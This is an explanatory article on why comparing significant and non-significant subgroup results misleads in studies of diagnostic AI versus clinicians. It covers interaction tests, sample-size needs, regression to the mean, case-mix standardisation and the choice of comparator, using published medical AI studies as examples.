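Testing each group of clinicians separately doesn't show whether an AI helps one group more than another, because neither test compares the groups. Researchers usually rely on such tests anyway. They find that juniors' gain from AI assistance is significant and seniors' gain is not, and they conclude that the AI helps juniors but not seniors. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this, because it makes each test stricter but still doesn't compare juniors with seniors.

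### One significant result beside one that isn't

Suppose that juniors gain 10 percentage points in accuracy with an AI's help and seniors gain 6, each with a standard error of 4 points. The juniors' gain is 2.5 standard errors above zero (p = 0.01) and the seniors' gain is 1.5 (p = 0.13). The difference between the two gains is 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, which gives p = 0.48.

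Studies often detect a gain in one group but not the other, even when the AI helps both equally. If a study has a 50% chance of detecting the gain in each group, it will detect it in exactly one of them half the time. Even with 80% power in each group, this happens in 32% of studies.

The statisticians Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, work through an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. In trials of women with an average age under 60, the treatment cut the risk of a fracture outside the spine by 33% (relative risk 0.67, p = 0.03). In trials of older women, it cut the risk by 12% (relative risk 0.88, p = 0.22). The treatment seems to work only in younger women, but a direct comparison takes four steps:

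1. Take the logarithm of each relative risk and of its confidence limits, because ratios follow the normal curve more closely on that scale. The relative risks become −0.40 and −0.13.
2. Divide the width of each 95% interval by 3.92, which is twice 1.96, to get the standard errors. They are 0.19 and 0.11.
3. Subtract one estimate from the other. The difference is −0.27, with a standard error of √(0.19² + 0.11²) = 0.22.
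4. Divide the difference by its standard error. The result is −1.24, or p = 0.2.

The trials therefore give no good evidence that the treatment works differently in the two age groups. Readers can run this test on any paper that reports an estimate and an interval for each subgroup, as long as the samples are large and the estimates come from different people.

Altman and Bland also warn against the opposite mistake of treating overlapping intervals as proof that two estimates don't differ. If both have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors.

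Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, compare two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it is not significant. The same problem can occur when the p-values are far from the 0.05 threshold. In the blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If they come from two identical experiments, the results are only 1.1 standard errors apart (p = 0.28).

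### The difference of differences

An interaction is a difference between subgroups in the size of an effect, so it is a difference of differences. If an AI scores 80% against the clinicians' 70% in cardiology, and 75% against 73% in neurology, the AI advantage is 10 points in cardiology and 2 points in neurology. The interaction is 8 points. When the four accuracies come from separate sets of answers, their variances add up:

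SE of the interaction = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ + p₄(1 − p₄)/n₄)

The test is simpler when the subgroups are clinicians who answered the same cases, because the AI's accuracy is the same in both comparisons and cancels out. AMIE's top-1 accuracy of 83% was 5 points above the fellows' 78% and 7 points below the residents' 90%. The interaction is 5 − (−7) = 12 points, which is the gap between the residents and the fellows. A claim that AMIE beats fellows but loses to residents is therefore a claim about the difference between two grades of ophthalmologist, and it is based on six people. Neither comparison with AMIE was significant (p = 0.056 for fellows and p = 0.14 for residents).

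Interactions need far larger samples than overall effects. Suppose that a study has N answers from the AI and N from clinicians, that each answer has a variance of σ², and that all answers are independent. The overall AI advantage has a standard error of √(2σ²/N). Splitting the cases into two equal subgroups leaves N/2 answers per side in each, so the AI advantage in one subgroup has a standard error of √(4σ²/N). The variances of the two subgroups add up, and the interaction has a standard error of

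√(4σ²/N + 4σ²/N) = √(8σ²/N) = 2 × √(2σ²/N)

When a study compares the AI's advantage between two subgroups of equal size and variance, the standard error of the difference (the interaction) is twice the standard error of the overall advantage. Halving a standard error takes four times as many cases, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall advantage with the same power takes four times as many cases. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

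The table applies this to an AI that is 80% accurate overall, against 70% for clinicians, with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold.

| What the study has to detect | AI advantage in the two subgroups | Cases per side, whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Overall advantage of 10 points | | 290 |
| Interaction of 20 points | 20 and 0 | 290 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 15 and 5 | 1,160 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 12.5 and 7.5 | 4,650 |

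A study just large enough to detect the overall advantage can detect an interaction only if the whole advantage comes from one of the subgroups. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample needed to detect an interaction quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

Detecting an interaction takes more cases when the subgroups are unequal in size. If one subgroup contains a share q of the cases, detecting an interaction as large as the AI's overall advantage takes 1/(q(1 − q)) times the sample needed to detect that advantage. This is 4 times the sample when the subgroups are equal, and about 11 times when a specialty makes up 10% of the cases.

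A small study can also greatly exaggerate the interactions it does detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman considers 1,000 studies, each with 80% power for the main effect, where the true interaction is half as large as that effect. Each study has only about 11% power to detect the interaction, so about 110 would report a significant one. In those 110, the estimated interaction would be about 3.5 times its true size on average, and in about four of them it would have the wrong sign.

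### Who gained from reading AMIE's answers

In the eye study, clinicians revised their diagnoses after reading AMIE's response. Sevgi and colleagues tested the improvement separately in each grade of clinician, using the 0-to-3 ranking score. The mean of this score equals the sum of the top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracies, so it can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Grade | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Mean score before | Mean score after | p for the change in score |
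|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% | 2.80 | 2.82 | 0.414 |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% | 2.50 | 2.71 | 0.022 |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% | 2.62 | 2.75 | 0.027 |

Sevgi and colleagues conclude that fellows and consultants improved but residents did not. They suggest that fellows and consultants may benefit more because some cases fall outside their usual fields. But none of the three tests compares one grade with another.

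The published gains and p-values allow a rough comparison. Each p-value implies how many standard errors the gain is from zero, and dividing the gain by that number gives a standard error of about 0.02 for residents, 0.09 for fellows and 0.06 for consultants. The fellows' gain exceeds the residents' by 0.19 (p about 0.05), and the consultants' gain exceeds the residents' by 0.11 (p about 0.08). The fellows' and consultants' gains hardly differ (p about 0.5).

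This comparison treats the nine clinicians as fixed, so it can't show whether the grades differ in general.

The residents also had less room to improve. They got 10 of 100 first diagnoses wrong, compared with the fellows' 22, and were already more accurate than AMIE. If the panel had happened to include residents who started at 80% accuracy, it might have shown a gain at every grade.

### Rare blood diseases and strokes

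Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians from one hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels: doctors just out of residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five cases three times, first alone, then after seeing a list of ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

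Before the physicians saw the list, both non-haematologist groups scored significantly lower than both haematologist groups (p from 0.002 to 0.04). Afterwards, no difference between the levels was significant, and Yu, Chen and colleagues write that the differences "were eliminated". But with seven people per group, even a true gap as large as the standard deviation between physicians would be significant in only about 40% of studies. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show whether the gap shrank a little, shrank a lot or disappeared.

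The paper also claims that the model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The two less experienced groups improved significantly and the two haematologist groups didn't, so this is again a comparison of p-values. Yu, Chen and colleagues based their sample size of 28 on a power calculation for an interaction between experience level and the three attempts, but the paper reports no test of that interaction.

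The same problem appears in a study of emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Twelve physicians chose between clot-dissolving drugs, surgical clot removal and standard medical care. Five were junior, five senior and two expert, and some were not stroke specialists. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a physician with or without recommendations from an AI system. Treatment accuracy was 88.6% with the AI and 73.1% without it (odds ratio 2.86).

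Yan and colleagues conclude that less experienced physicians gained most from the AI. The odds ratio was 3.96 (95% interval 2.64 to 5.96) for junior non-specialists and 3.22 (2.13 to 4.87) for senior non-specialists. Altman and Bland's method gives a ratio of 1.23 between these (0.69 to 2.20, p = 0.49). For classifying the cause of the stroke, the odds ratios were 4.66 and 4.27 (p = 0.78 for the difference). The experts' gain was positive but not significant, and there were only two experts.

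The published intervals also look too narrow. The study enrolled 161 patients, and Yan and colleagues say a single physician judged each case once. The interval for the overall odds ratio is 2.27 to 3.60, which would take about 2,200 independent decisions. With 161, it would run from about 1.2 to 6.7. Either physicians judged the cases more often than the methods state, or the analysis counted some decisions more than once. If the true intervals are wider, the evidence for a difference between juniors and seniors is weaker still.

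### A test with 140 radiologists

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test of who benefits from AI. The study used chest X-rays from 324 patients and covered 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the error was the distance between this and the reference probability. The gain from AI was the radiologist's average error without AI minus the average error with it.

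The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, half of them with AI predictions. In the other, 33 radiologists each read 60 cases both with and without AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

Individual gains ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points of error, so some radiologists did worse with AI. To see how well an ideal predictor could separate the radiologists, the researchers adjusted the actual gains for measurement noise and sorted the radiologists by the results. The top half averaged a gain of 0.47 and the bottom half −0.36, a gap of 0.83.

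The researchers then tried to predict the gain from three traits that 136 of the radiologists had reported in a survey: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. They used a model with all three traits to split the radiologists into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less. The group predicted to gain more actually gained slightly less, 0.07 compared with 0.09.

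None of the traits predicted the overall gain on its own either. Across the 15 separate findings, only one of 45 tests gave p below 0.05, where about two would be expected by chance, and it didn't survive a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The researchers repeated the analysis using the area under the curve to measure accuracy and again found no reliable predictor.

The AI's own accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings.

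Finding no difference among 140 radiologists is more informative than finding none in a panel of nine, but it does not rule one out. If we treat the two groups as independent, the interval for the difference between their gains runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, so the three traits could explain up to about half of the 0.83 gap that an ideal predictor would find.

The average gain was also close to zero, at about 0.08 on a 100-point scale, so this AI gave the less experienced readers little to benefit from. Everyone in the study was a radiologist, so the results don't show how much an emergency doctor or a medical trainee would gain.

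### Regression to the mean

Yu, Moehring and colleagues also tested the common belief that clinicians who perform poorly without AI gain the most from it. Their data seemed to confirm this at first, but no longer did after they changed one step in the analysis.

A clinician's measured accuracy is partly skill and partly luck. Someone who scores badly on 40 cases has probably been somewhat unlucky and will tend to score better on the next 40, with or without AI. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let t be a clinician's true accuracy, g the true gain from AI, and e and e′ the luck in the tests without and with AI:

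accuracy without AI = t + e
accuracy with AI = t + g + e′
measured gain = g + e′ − e

The luck e appears in the accuracy without AI with a plus sign and in the gain with a minus sign. Bad luck without AI therefore lowers a clinician's apparent skill and raises the apparent gain by the same amount. If g is the same for everyone, the slope of a line that predicts the gain from the accuracy without AI is

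−Var(e) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

Suppose the AI helps all clinicians equally, and their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 40 cases each, the variance due to chance is 0.7 × 0.3/40 = 0.00525, and the slope of measured gain against baseline score is −0.00525/(0.01 + 0.00525) = −0.34. If researchers split the clinicians into halves by baseline score, the low scorers would seem to gain about 7 points more than the high scorers.

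Split sampling addresses this problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another, so the chance errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Chance error in the skill measurement still pulls the slope of gain against skill towards zero, and the researchers corrected for this as well.

When Yu, Moehring and colleagues used the same cases to measure radiologists' error without AI and their gain from it, each extra point of error predicted an extra gain of 0.36 points (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also tended to make smaller errors with it, so the AI did not reverse their order.

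This problem arises when researchers group clinicians by their test scores. Grouping by seniority is safer because seniority doesn't depend on the scores, but luck can still affect the average of a group of three people. If the three fellows in the eye study had an unlucky set of vignettes or a bad day, their starting scores would be low and they would have more errors to correct.

### An interaction test for rare bone diseases

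Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, directly tested whether the AI's effect differed by seniority. They gave 40 written cases to 27 attending orthopaedic physicians, whom they call intermediate, and 15 associate chief or chief physicians, whom they call senior. The physicians diagnosed every case unaided, then again the same day after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 90% accurate by itself. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among the intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the senior physicians.

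Li and colleagues analysed all 3,360 diagnoses in a mixed model with terms for seniority, AI assistance and their interaction. The model also allowed for differences between physicians, cases and combinations of the two. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.10). They state that this is not evidence of equal benefit, because they had not designed the study to detect an interaction, and they call for larger studies.

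The p-value is probably rough, because the model's estimates of variation are implausibly large. The estimated standard deviation between cases is about 23 on the log-odds scale, where a change of 5 is enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 99%. The estimates are probably this large because no physician changed a right answer to a wrong one, so the data contain little information about chance variation.

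A simpler calculation that uses one gain per physician is more informative. All 42 physicians improved, by 17.5 to 35 points, which suggests that the gains had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Intermediate physicians gained 1.9 points more than seniors on average, with an interval from roughly −1 to 4.5. The two grades probably gained a similar number of points on these 40 cases.

But the answer depends on the scale. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, give an invented example in which a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The gain is twice as large in the second group when measured in percentage points, but the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both. The orthopaedic data even change direction:

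| Measure of the gain | Intermediate physicians | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Share of initial errors corrected | 46% | 60% |

The intermediate physicians gained slightly more in percentage points, but the seniors had a larger odds ratio, which is the scale the mixed model uses. Percentage points are more useful to a hospital because they give the number of extra correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Kowall and colleagues note that reporting guidelines recommend giving both absolute and relative effects.

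### Whether less experienced clinicians gain more

Less experienced clinicians seem to gain more from AI in several recent studies. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed studies of AI that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Trainees, junior doctors, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally gained the most accuracy, mainly because they missed fewer fractures. Experienced radiologists gained less, although some read faster. In the RareSeek-R1 study, junior physicians gained 17 points, middle-grade physicians 12 and seniors 9. The studies of blood diseases and strokes showed the same order.

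There is a simple reason to expect this. If a clinician with accuracy p adopts a share w of an AI's answers at random, and the AI's accuracy is A, the expected gain is

w × (A − p)

If an AI is 90% accurate and clinicians adopt half of its answers, a clinician who starts at 40% accuracy gains 25 points and one who starts at 80% gains 5. A clinician who is more accurate than the AI gets worse. This calculation is only a starting point, because clinicians can often tell which of the AI's suggestions are good. The senior orthopaedic physicians had less room to improve but accepted more of the corrections they needed, and they gained almost as much as their less experienced colleagues.

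Two studies are evidence against a general rule that junior doctors gain most from AI. In the study of 140 radiologists, experience didn't predict gain, and in the eye study, the most junior doctors gained least. The eye study is weak evidence because it has only three people per grade. The radiologist study is much stronger, but its AI hardly improved the average reader's performance, so it could not have shown a large gain for juniors.

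The fracture review covers many more readers and studies than any of the small panels, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But Glinkowski and colleagues did not pool the results or formally score each study's quality, and they summarise the direction of the effects without testing the interaction. If the underlying studies tended to highlight subgroups with significant gains, the review would reflect that.

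The two sets of findings are compatible if the clinician's starting accuracy relative to the AI's matters more than years in practice. Non-specialists probably gain more accuracy points from an accurate AI on tasks outside their field. Among doctors who specialise in the task, the evidence that the less experienced gain more is weak. A hospital that gave the AI only to its junior radiologists would be relying on a trait that did not predict benefit in the largest of these tests.

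### A larger margin on complex cases

Interaction tests work the same way for subgroups of cases. Doctorina is a commercial AI system that interviews patients by text and suggests a diagnosis, tests and treatment. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared it with eight physicians in 150 simulated Polish consultations. Several of the researchers work for the company, including one of its founders. Doctorina's first-listed diagnosis was correct in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians, a difference of 25.0 percentage points (17.7 to 32.7).

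The cases had three levels of complexity:

| Complexity | Cases | Doctorina | Physicians | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% | 19.6 points |
| Level 2 | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% | 31.5 points |
| Level 3 (highest) | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3 points |

The advantage more than doubles from the simplest cases to the most complex. But when Nkansah and colleagues compared the advantages at each pair of complexity levels, every interaction interval included zero, both for diagnosis and for the quality of the proposed tests and treatment. They describe the data as compatible with a similar advantage at all three levels.

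The data are also compatible with a much larger advantage for Doctorina on complex cases. If the difference between Doctorina and the physicians varies as much between cases within each level as it does overall, the interval for how much larger the advantage is at level 3 than at level 1 runs from about −2 to 49 points. On the same assumption, a test for a steady rise across all three levels, which uses the data better than comparing levels in pairs, would give p of about 0.04. However, this test was chosen after seeing the results, covers one of four outcomes, and treats the eight physicians as fixed.

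A new study could settle the question by including many more complex cases. With 100 cases at level 1 and 100 at level 3, the standard error of the interaction would be about 7 points, about half the standard error with 97 and 15. If the true interaction were 20 points, the study would have about 85% power to detect it.

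## When subgroups differ in more than specialty or seniority

With enough cases, an interaction test can show that the AI advantage is larger in one subgroup than in another, but not why. Senior and junior doctors often differ in the patients they see, the hospitals they work in and their reasons for joining a study. Any of these can produce a difference that looks like an effect of seniority. A larger sample measures that difference more precisely but doesn't separate seniority from the other factors.

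### Equal doctors with unequal cases

Suppose senior and junior doctors are equally good, and both diagnose 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones correctly. Their hospital sends most of the hard cases to the seniors, so 80% of the seniors' cases are hard, compared with 20% of the juniors'. An AI diagnoses all the cases and gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right.

The seniors' accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, and the juniors' is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The same calculation gives the AI's accuracy on each grade's cases.

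| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Seniors' cases (80% hard) | Juniors' cases (20% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors of either grade | 90% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| AI | 90% | 60% | 66% | 84% |
| AI advantage | 0 points | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |

A paper with these results could report that the AI beats seniors by 8 points and juniors by only 2. With 10,000 answers from the AI and 10,000 from clinicians in each grade, that 6-point difference would be about seven standard errors from zero, so the interaction test would be highly significant even though the two grades are identical.

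The error grows if researchers compare both grades with the AI's overall accuracy, which is 75% when each grade contributes half of the cases. The AI would then appear 17 points more accurate than the seniors and 7 points less accurate than the juniors.

Readers can often detect unequal case mix from the AI's own results. The same system scored 66% on one set of cases and 84% on the other, so the cases must have differed. The check works only if a paper reports the AI's accuracy separately for each subgroup's cases. It can also miss a difference, because cases that are hard for doctors aren't always hard for an AI.

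### A common case mix

Direct standardisation removes the effect of case mix by asking how each subgroup would have scored on the same blend of cases. Researchers sort the cases into levels of difficulty, calculate each subgroup's accuracy at each level, and average these accuracies with the same weights for everyone:

standardised accuracy = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the subgroup's accuracy on the first level of difficulty and w₁ is that level's share of the common case mix. With half easy and half hard cases, seniors and juniors both have a standardised accuracy of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. The AI's is 75%, which is 5 percentage points higher than either group's.

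The size of the advantage still depends on the weights. In this example it is 10 points multiplied by the share of hard cases, so it would be 2 points at a clinic with 20% hard cases and 8 points at a referral centre with 80%. A standardised result is useful to a hospital only if the weights are similar to its own mix of patients.

Standardisation also has a price in precision. The standard error of a standardised accuracy is

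√(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …)

where n₁ is the number of answers at the first level. If the juniors gave 100 answers, only 20 concerned hard cases, and those 20 now make up half of the result. The standard error rises from 3.8 points to 5.8. If the juniors had seen no hard cases at all, the study would contain no information about how they handle them, and no choice of weights could supply it.

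The method corrects only for the differences that the difficulty labels capture. Suppose the hard cases are of two kinds, and doctors of either grade get 60% of one kind right and 40% of the other. If three-quarters of the seniors' hard cases are of the harder kind, against one-quarter of the juniors', the standardised accuracies are 67.5% for seniors and 72.5% for juniors. The gap has shrunk from more than 20 points to 5, but it should be zero. Researchers should also rate difficulty without looking at the participants' answers. If "hard" means that the seniors got a case wrong, the seniors will score badly on hard cases by definition.

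Giving every subgroup the same cases, or assigning cases at random, is better than standardisation, which is for studies that used doctors' own patients and can no longer do either.

### Hospital tier, recruitment and the meaning of "senior"

A comparison of hospital tiers can reflect differences between doctors or between hospitals, depending on where the cases came from. In Li and colleagues' study of rare bone diseases, the language models and all 42 physicians worked from the same 40 Chinese cases, so splitting the physicians by tier would compare them on identical material. If each hospital instead supplies its own patients' records, the tiers also differ in their patients, the laboratory tests they can run and how complete their records are. Referred patients may also arrive at a tertiary hospital with an earlier diagnosis in their notes, which makes a rare disease easier to identify.

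The accuracy of the reference standard can also differ by hospital tier. Suppose the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 2% of patients in tertiary hospitals, where biopsies and genetic tests are easier to obtain, and for 10% in secondary hospitals. An AI with a true accuracy of 90% in both groups would score about 88% in the first and 81% in the second, if its answers never matched the wrong records. Doctors at the secondary hospitals might lose fewer points, because they may share the habits of the colleagues who wrote the records. The AI would then seem to do worse against secondary-hospital doctors, partly because of errors in the recorded diagnoses.

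Recruitment can affect each grade differently. If every junior doctor at a hospital takes part because a supervisor asks them to, but only the better half of the seniors volunteer, the seniors in the study will score higher on average than seniors at that hospital in general. If seniors' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is 8 points, because the upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean. Recruiting from one hospital adds another problem, because its training and case load affect everyone in the panel. The 28 physicians in the blood-disease study all came from one hospital in Chengdu, so the differences between their four levels could partly reflect how that hospital trains its staff.

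Open online panels draw on more places, but researchers know less about who answered. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with the majority vote of respondents on 1,426 case questions from the medical website Medscape. A majority vote can be more or less accurate than a typical respondent. If nine people answer a yes-or-no question independently, their majority is right 90% of the time when each has a 70% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore makes easy subjects look easier and hard ones harder, and it can exaggerate differences in the AI advantage between specialties.

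Even when the cases and the recruitment are the same for everyone, the definition of "senior" can decide the result. In the AMIE panel, everyone except the residents had more than six years of experience, and two reasonable definitions give different findings from the same 300 answers:

| Definition of "senior" | Seniors' accuracy | Juniors' accuracy | AMIE's advantage over seniors | AMIE's advantage over juniors |
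|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years of experience | 80.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points | −7.0 points |
| Consultant grade | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0 points | −1.0 point |

A paper using the first definition could report that AMIE outperforms senior ophthalmologists and trails junior ones, while a paper using the second would have almost nothing to report.

Researchers who pick a cut-point after seeing the data will tend to pick one that produces a finding. In a large panel divided equally into four bands of experience, separated at 5, 10 and 15 years, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of the three cut-points gives a significant result even if experience makes no difference. The chance is higher if the researchers can set the cut-point at any number of years. A correction for three tests would deal with the 12% case, but readers can apply one only if the researchers report how many cut-points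 they tried.

### Residents ahead of consultants

In the eye study, residents outscored consultants by 7 points and fellows by 12. Every grade answered the same 100 vignettes, so case mix can't explain the gap. Sevgi and colleagues attribute the residents' lead to their work in general ophthalmology and their closeness to exams.

The way the researchers built the vignettes gives this explanation some support. They chose conditions by matching the outline of the American Board of Ophthalmology's written exam with a standard course for trainees and a widely used manual, and senior residents helped write the cases. The test was therefore close to what a resident studies.

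Most of the vignettes were outside each specialist's field. The panel's listed subspecialty interests are cornea, cataract, glaucoma, uveitis and retina, and only 51 of the 100 vignettes belong to those five. A retina specialist with a random third of the vignettes would have had about four on the retina. The scores for fellows and consultants therefore come from specialists working as generalists, which makes them relevant to an emergency eye clinic but not to a retina clinic.

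Chance alone explains the same order. If the three grades were equally good, the residents would still come first in one study out of three. With a standard deviation of 10 points between colleagues, the 12-point gap between residents and fellows gives p of about 0.2, and the 7-point gap between residents and consultants is smaller than its standard error. Three physicians differed widely on *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which doctors question a simulated patient, with an accuracy of 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points.

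The explanation also came after the result. If the consultants had scored highest, their longer experience would have explained it just as well. In the panel of 263 clinicians who diagnosed childhood rashes, the specialists did outscore the residents.

If nearness to exams explains the difference between residents and fellows, fellows should match residents on vignettes from their own subspecialty and fall behind on the rest. The AMIE panel is too small to test this, since each fellow would have answered only about two to five vignettes in their own field. A new study would need many more fellows, a set of exam-style vignettes and a set of cases from ordinary clinics. Until then, the exam explanation is a reasonable guess, and the difference itself may not exist.

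### Senior residents ahead of professors

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, found that the order by seniority reversed only with AI support. Three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents sorted the same 100 eardrum photographs into chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they repeated the task with predictions from an image-recognition model that was 95% accurate on its own.

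| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI | Followed the AI when it contradicted their first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 50 of 76 (65.8%) |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 157 of 187 (84.0%) |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 188 of 236 (79.7%) |

Without AI, accuracy rose with seniority as one would expect. With AI, the senior residents overtook the professors by 4.1 points (p = 0.03).

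The professors lost little accuracy by rejecting the model's advice, although the last column suggests that they trusted their own judgement too much. Copying the model every time would have scored 95%, more than any group did. The professors rejected its advice 26 times and were right in 11 of those cases. Following the model in all 26 would have lost those 11 correct answers and gained at most 15, so the professors would have gained at most four correct answers in 300 readings, or 1.3 points.

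Most of the gap came from images on which the reader's first diagnosis had already matched the model's. The second time, the professors got 14 of their 224 readings of these images wrong, and the senior residents got 10 of 313 wrong. In at least 12 of the professors' 14 errors, a professor had abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the model's. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation in the same reader over three months, not to the AI. If they are right, a few errors by three people account for much of the reversal.

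Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value of 0.03 accounts for several clinicians reading the same image but not for one clinician reading many images. An analysis with one score per clinician would reach p = 0.05 only if clinicians of the same grade typically differed by about two points or less when using the AI. If they typically differed by five points, p would be about 0.3.

The residents were also still in training during the study. Everyone worked without AI first and with it three months later, so the residents may have improved over those months anyway, which would inflate their gain more than the professors'. Yi and colleagues therefore advise caution about the residents' improvement in particular.

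The choice of images may also have put the professors at a disadvantage. Two experienced otologists labelled the photographs independently, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. This probably removed some of the difficult images, where long experience might help most. The large gains at every grade are much better supported than the ranking of the grades when using AI. Even the smallest gain, 11 points for the professors, had p below 0.001, though that p-value ignores the same clustering.

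### Generalists against MAI-DxO

Researchers choose the comparator, the group of clinicians whose accuracy the AI has to beat, before any subgroup analysis begins. The main dispute over Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has been about that choice. The system has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading theory. It starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is confident enough to commit to a diagnosis.

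*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), reported the first results. It used 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, ranging from pneumonia caused by Covid-19 to rare tumours. In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO was right in 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. Seventeen of the physicians were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience.

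The two headline figures come from different sets of cases. The AI answered all 304, while each physician answered about 36 of the 56 most recent. This difference probably didn't favour the AI, since AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set.

Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the diagnoses covered so many fields. They argue that no single doctor could be expected to master them all, and they ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with hospital teams of generalists and specialists. They also told the physicians not to use search engines, because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer.

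Critics objected to both decisions. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, point out that the physicians worked without textbooks or colleagues, which real doctors have, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The paper that followed in *Science* in October 2026 dealt with part of this. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the new figures:

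| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

Allowing textbooks and web searches reduced the AI's advantage by 14 points, although the AI did not change. The advantage was another 14 points smaller on emergency admissions, where the AI's accuracy was nearly the same but the physicians' was higher. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) summarises the main result as more than twice the accuracy of general physicians, which is correct for the second row and names the comparison group.

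박 reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raises the same objection. To meet it, a study would have to recruit specialists and also send each case to the right one. Suppose that specialists diagnose 60% of such cases in their own field and 15% elsewhere, and that the cases are spread evenly over ten fields. Specialists who receive cases at random would average 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15% = 19.5%, about the same as the generalists in the preprint. If each case went to the matching specialist, the same doctors would average 60%. An AI with 83% accuracy would then lead by 63.5 points when cases are assigned at random and by 23 points when they are matched.

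The comparator affects specialty subgroups in the same way. Generalists probably do best in fields close to their daily work and worst on rare cancers or inherited diseases. If a study divided the journal cases by specialty, the AI's advantage would tend to be largest in the fields generalists know least. A 60-point advantage in oncology would then mean that family doctors struggle with unusual cancers, not that the AI beats oncologists.

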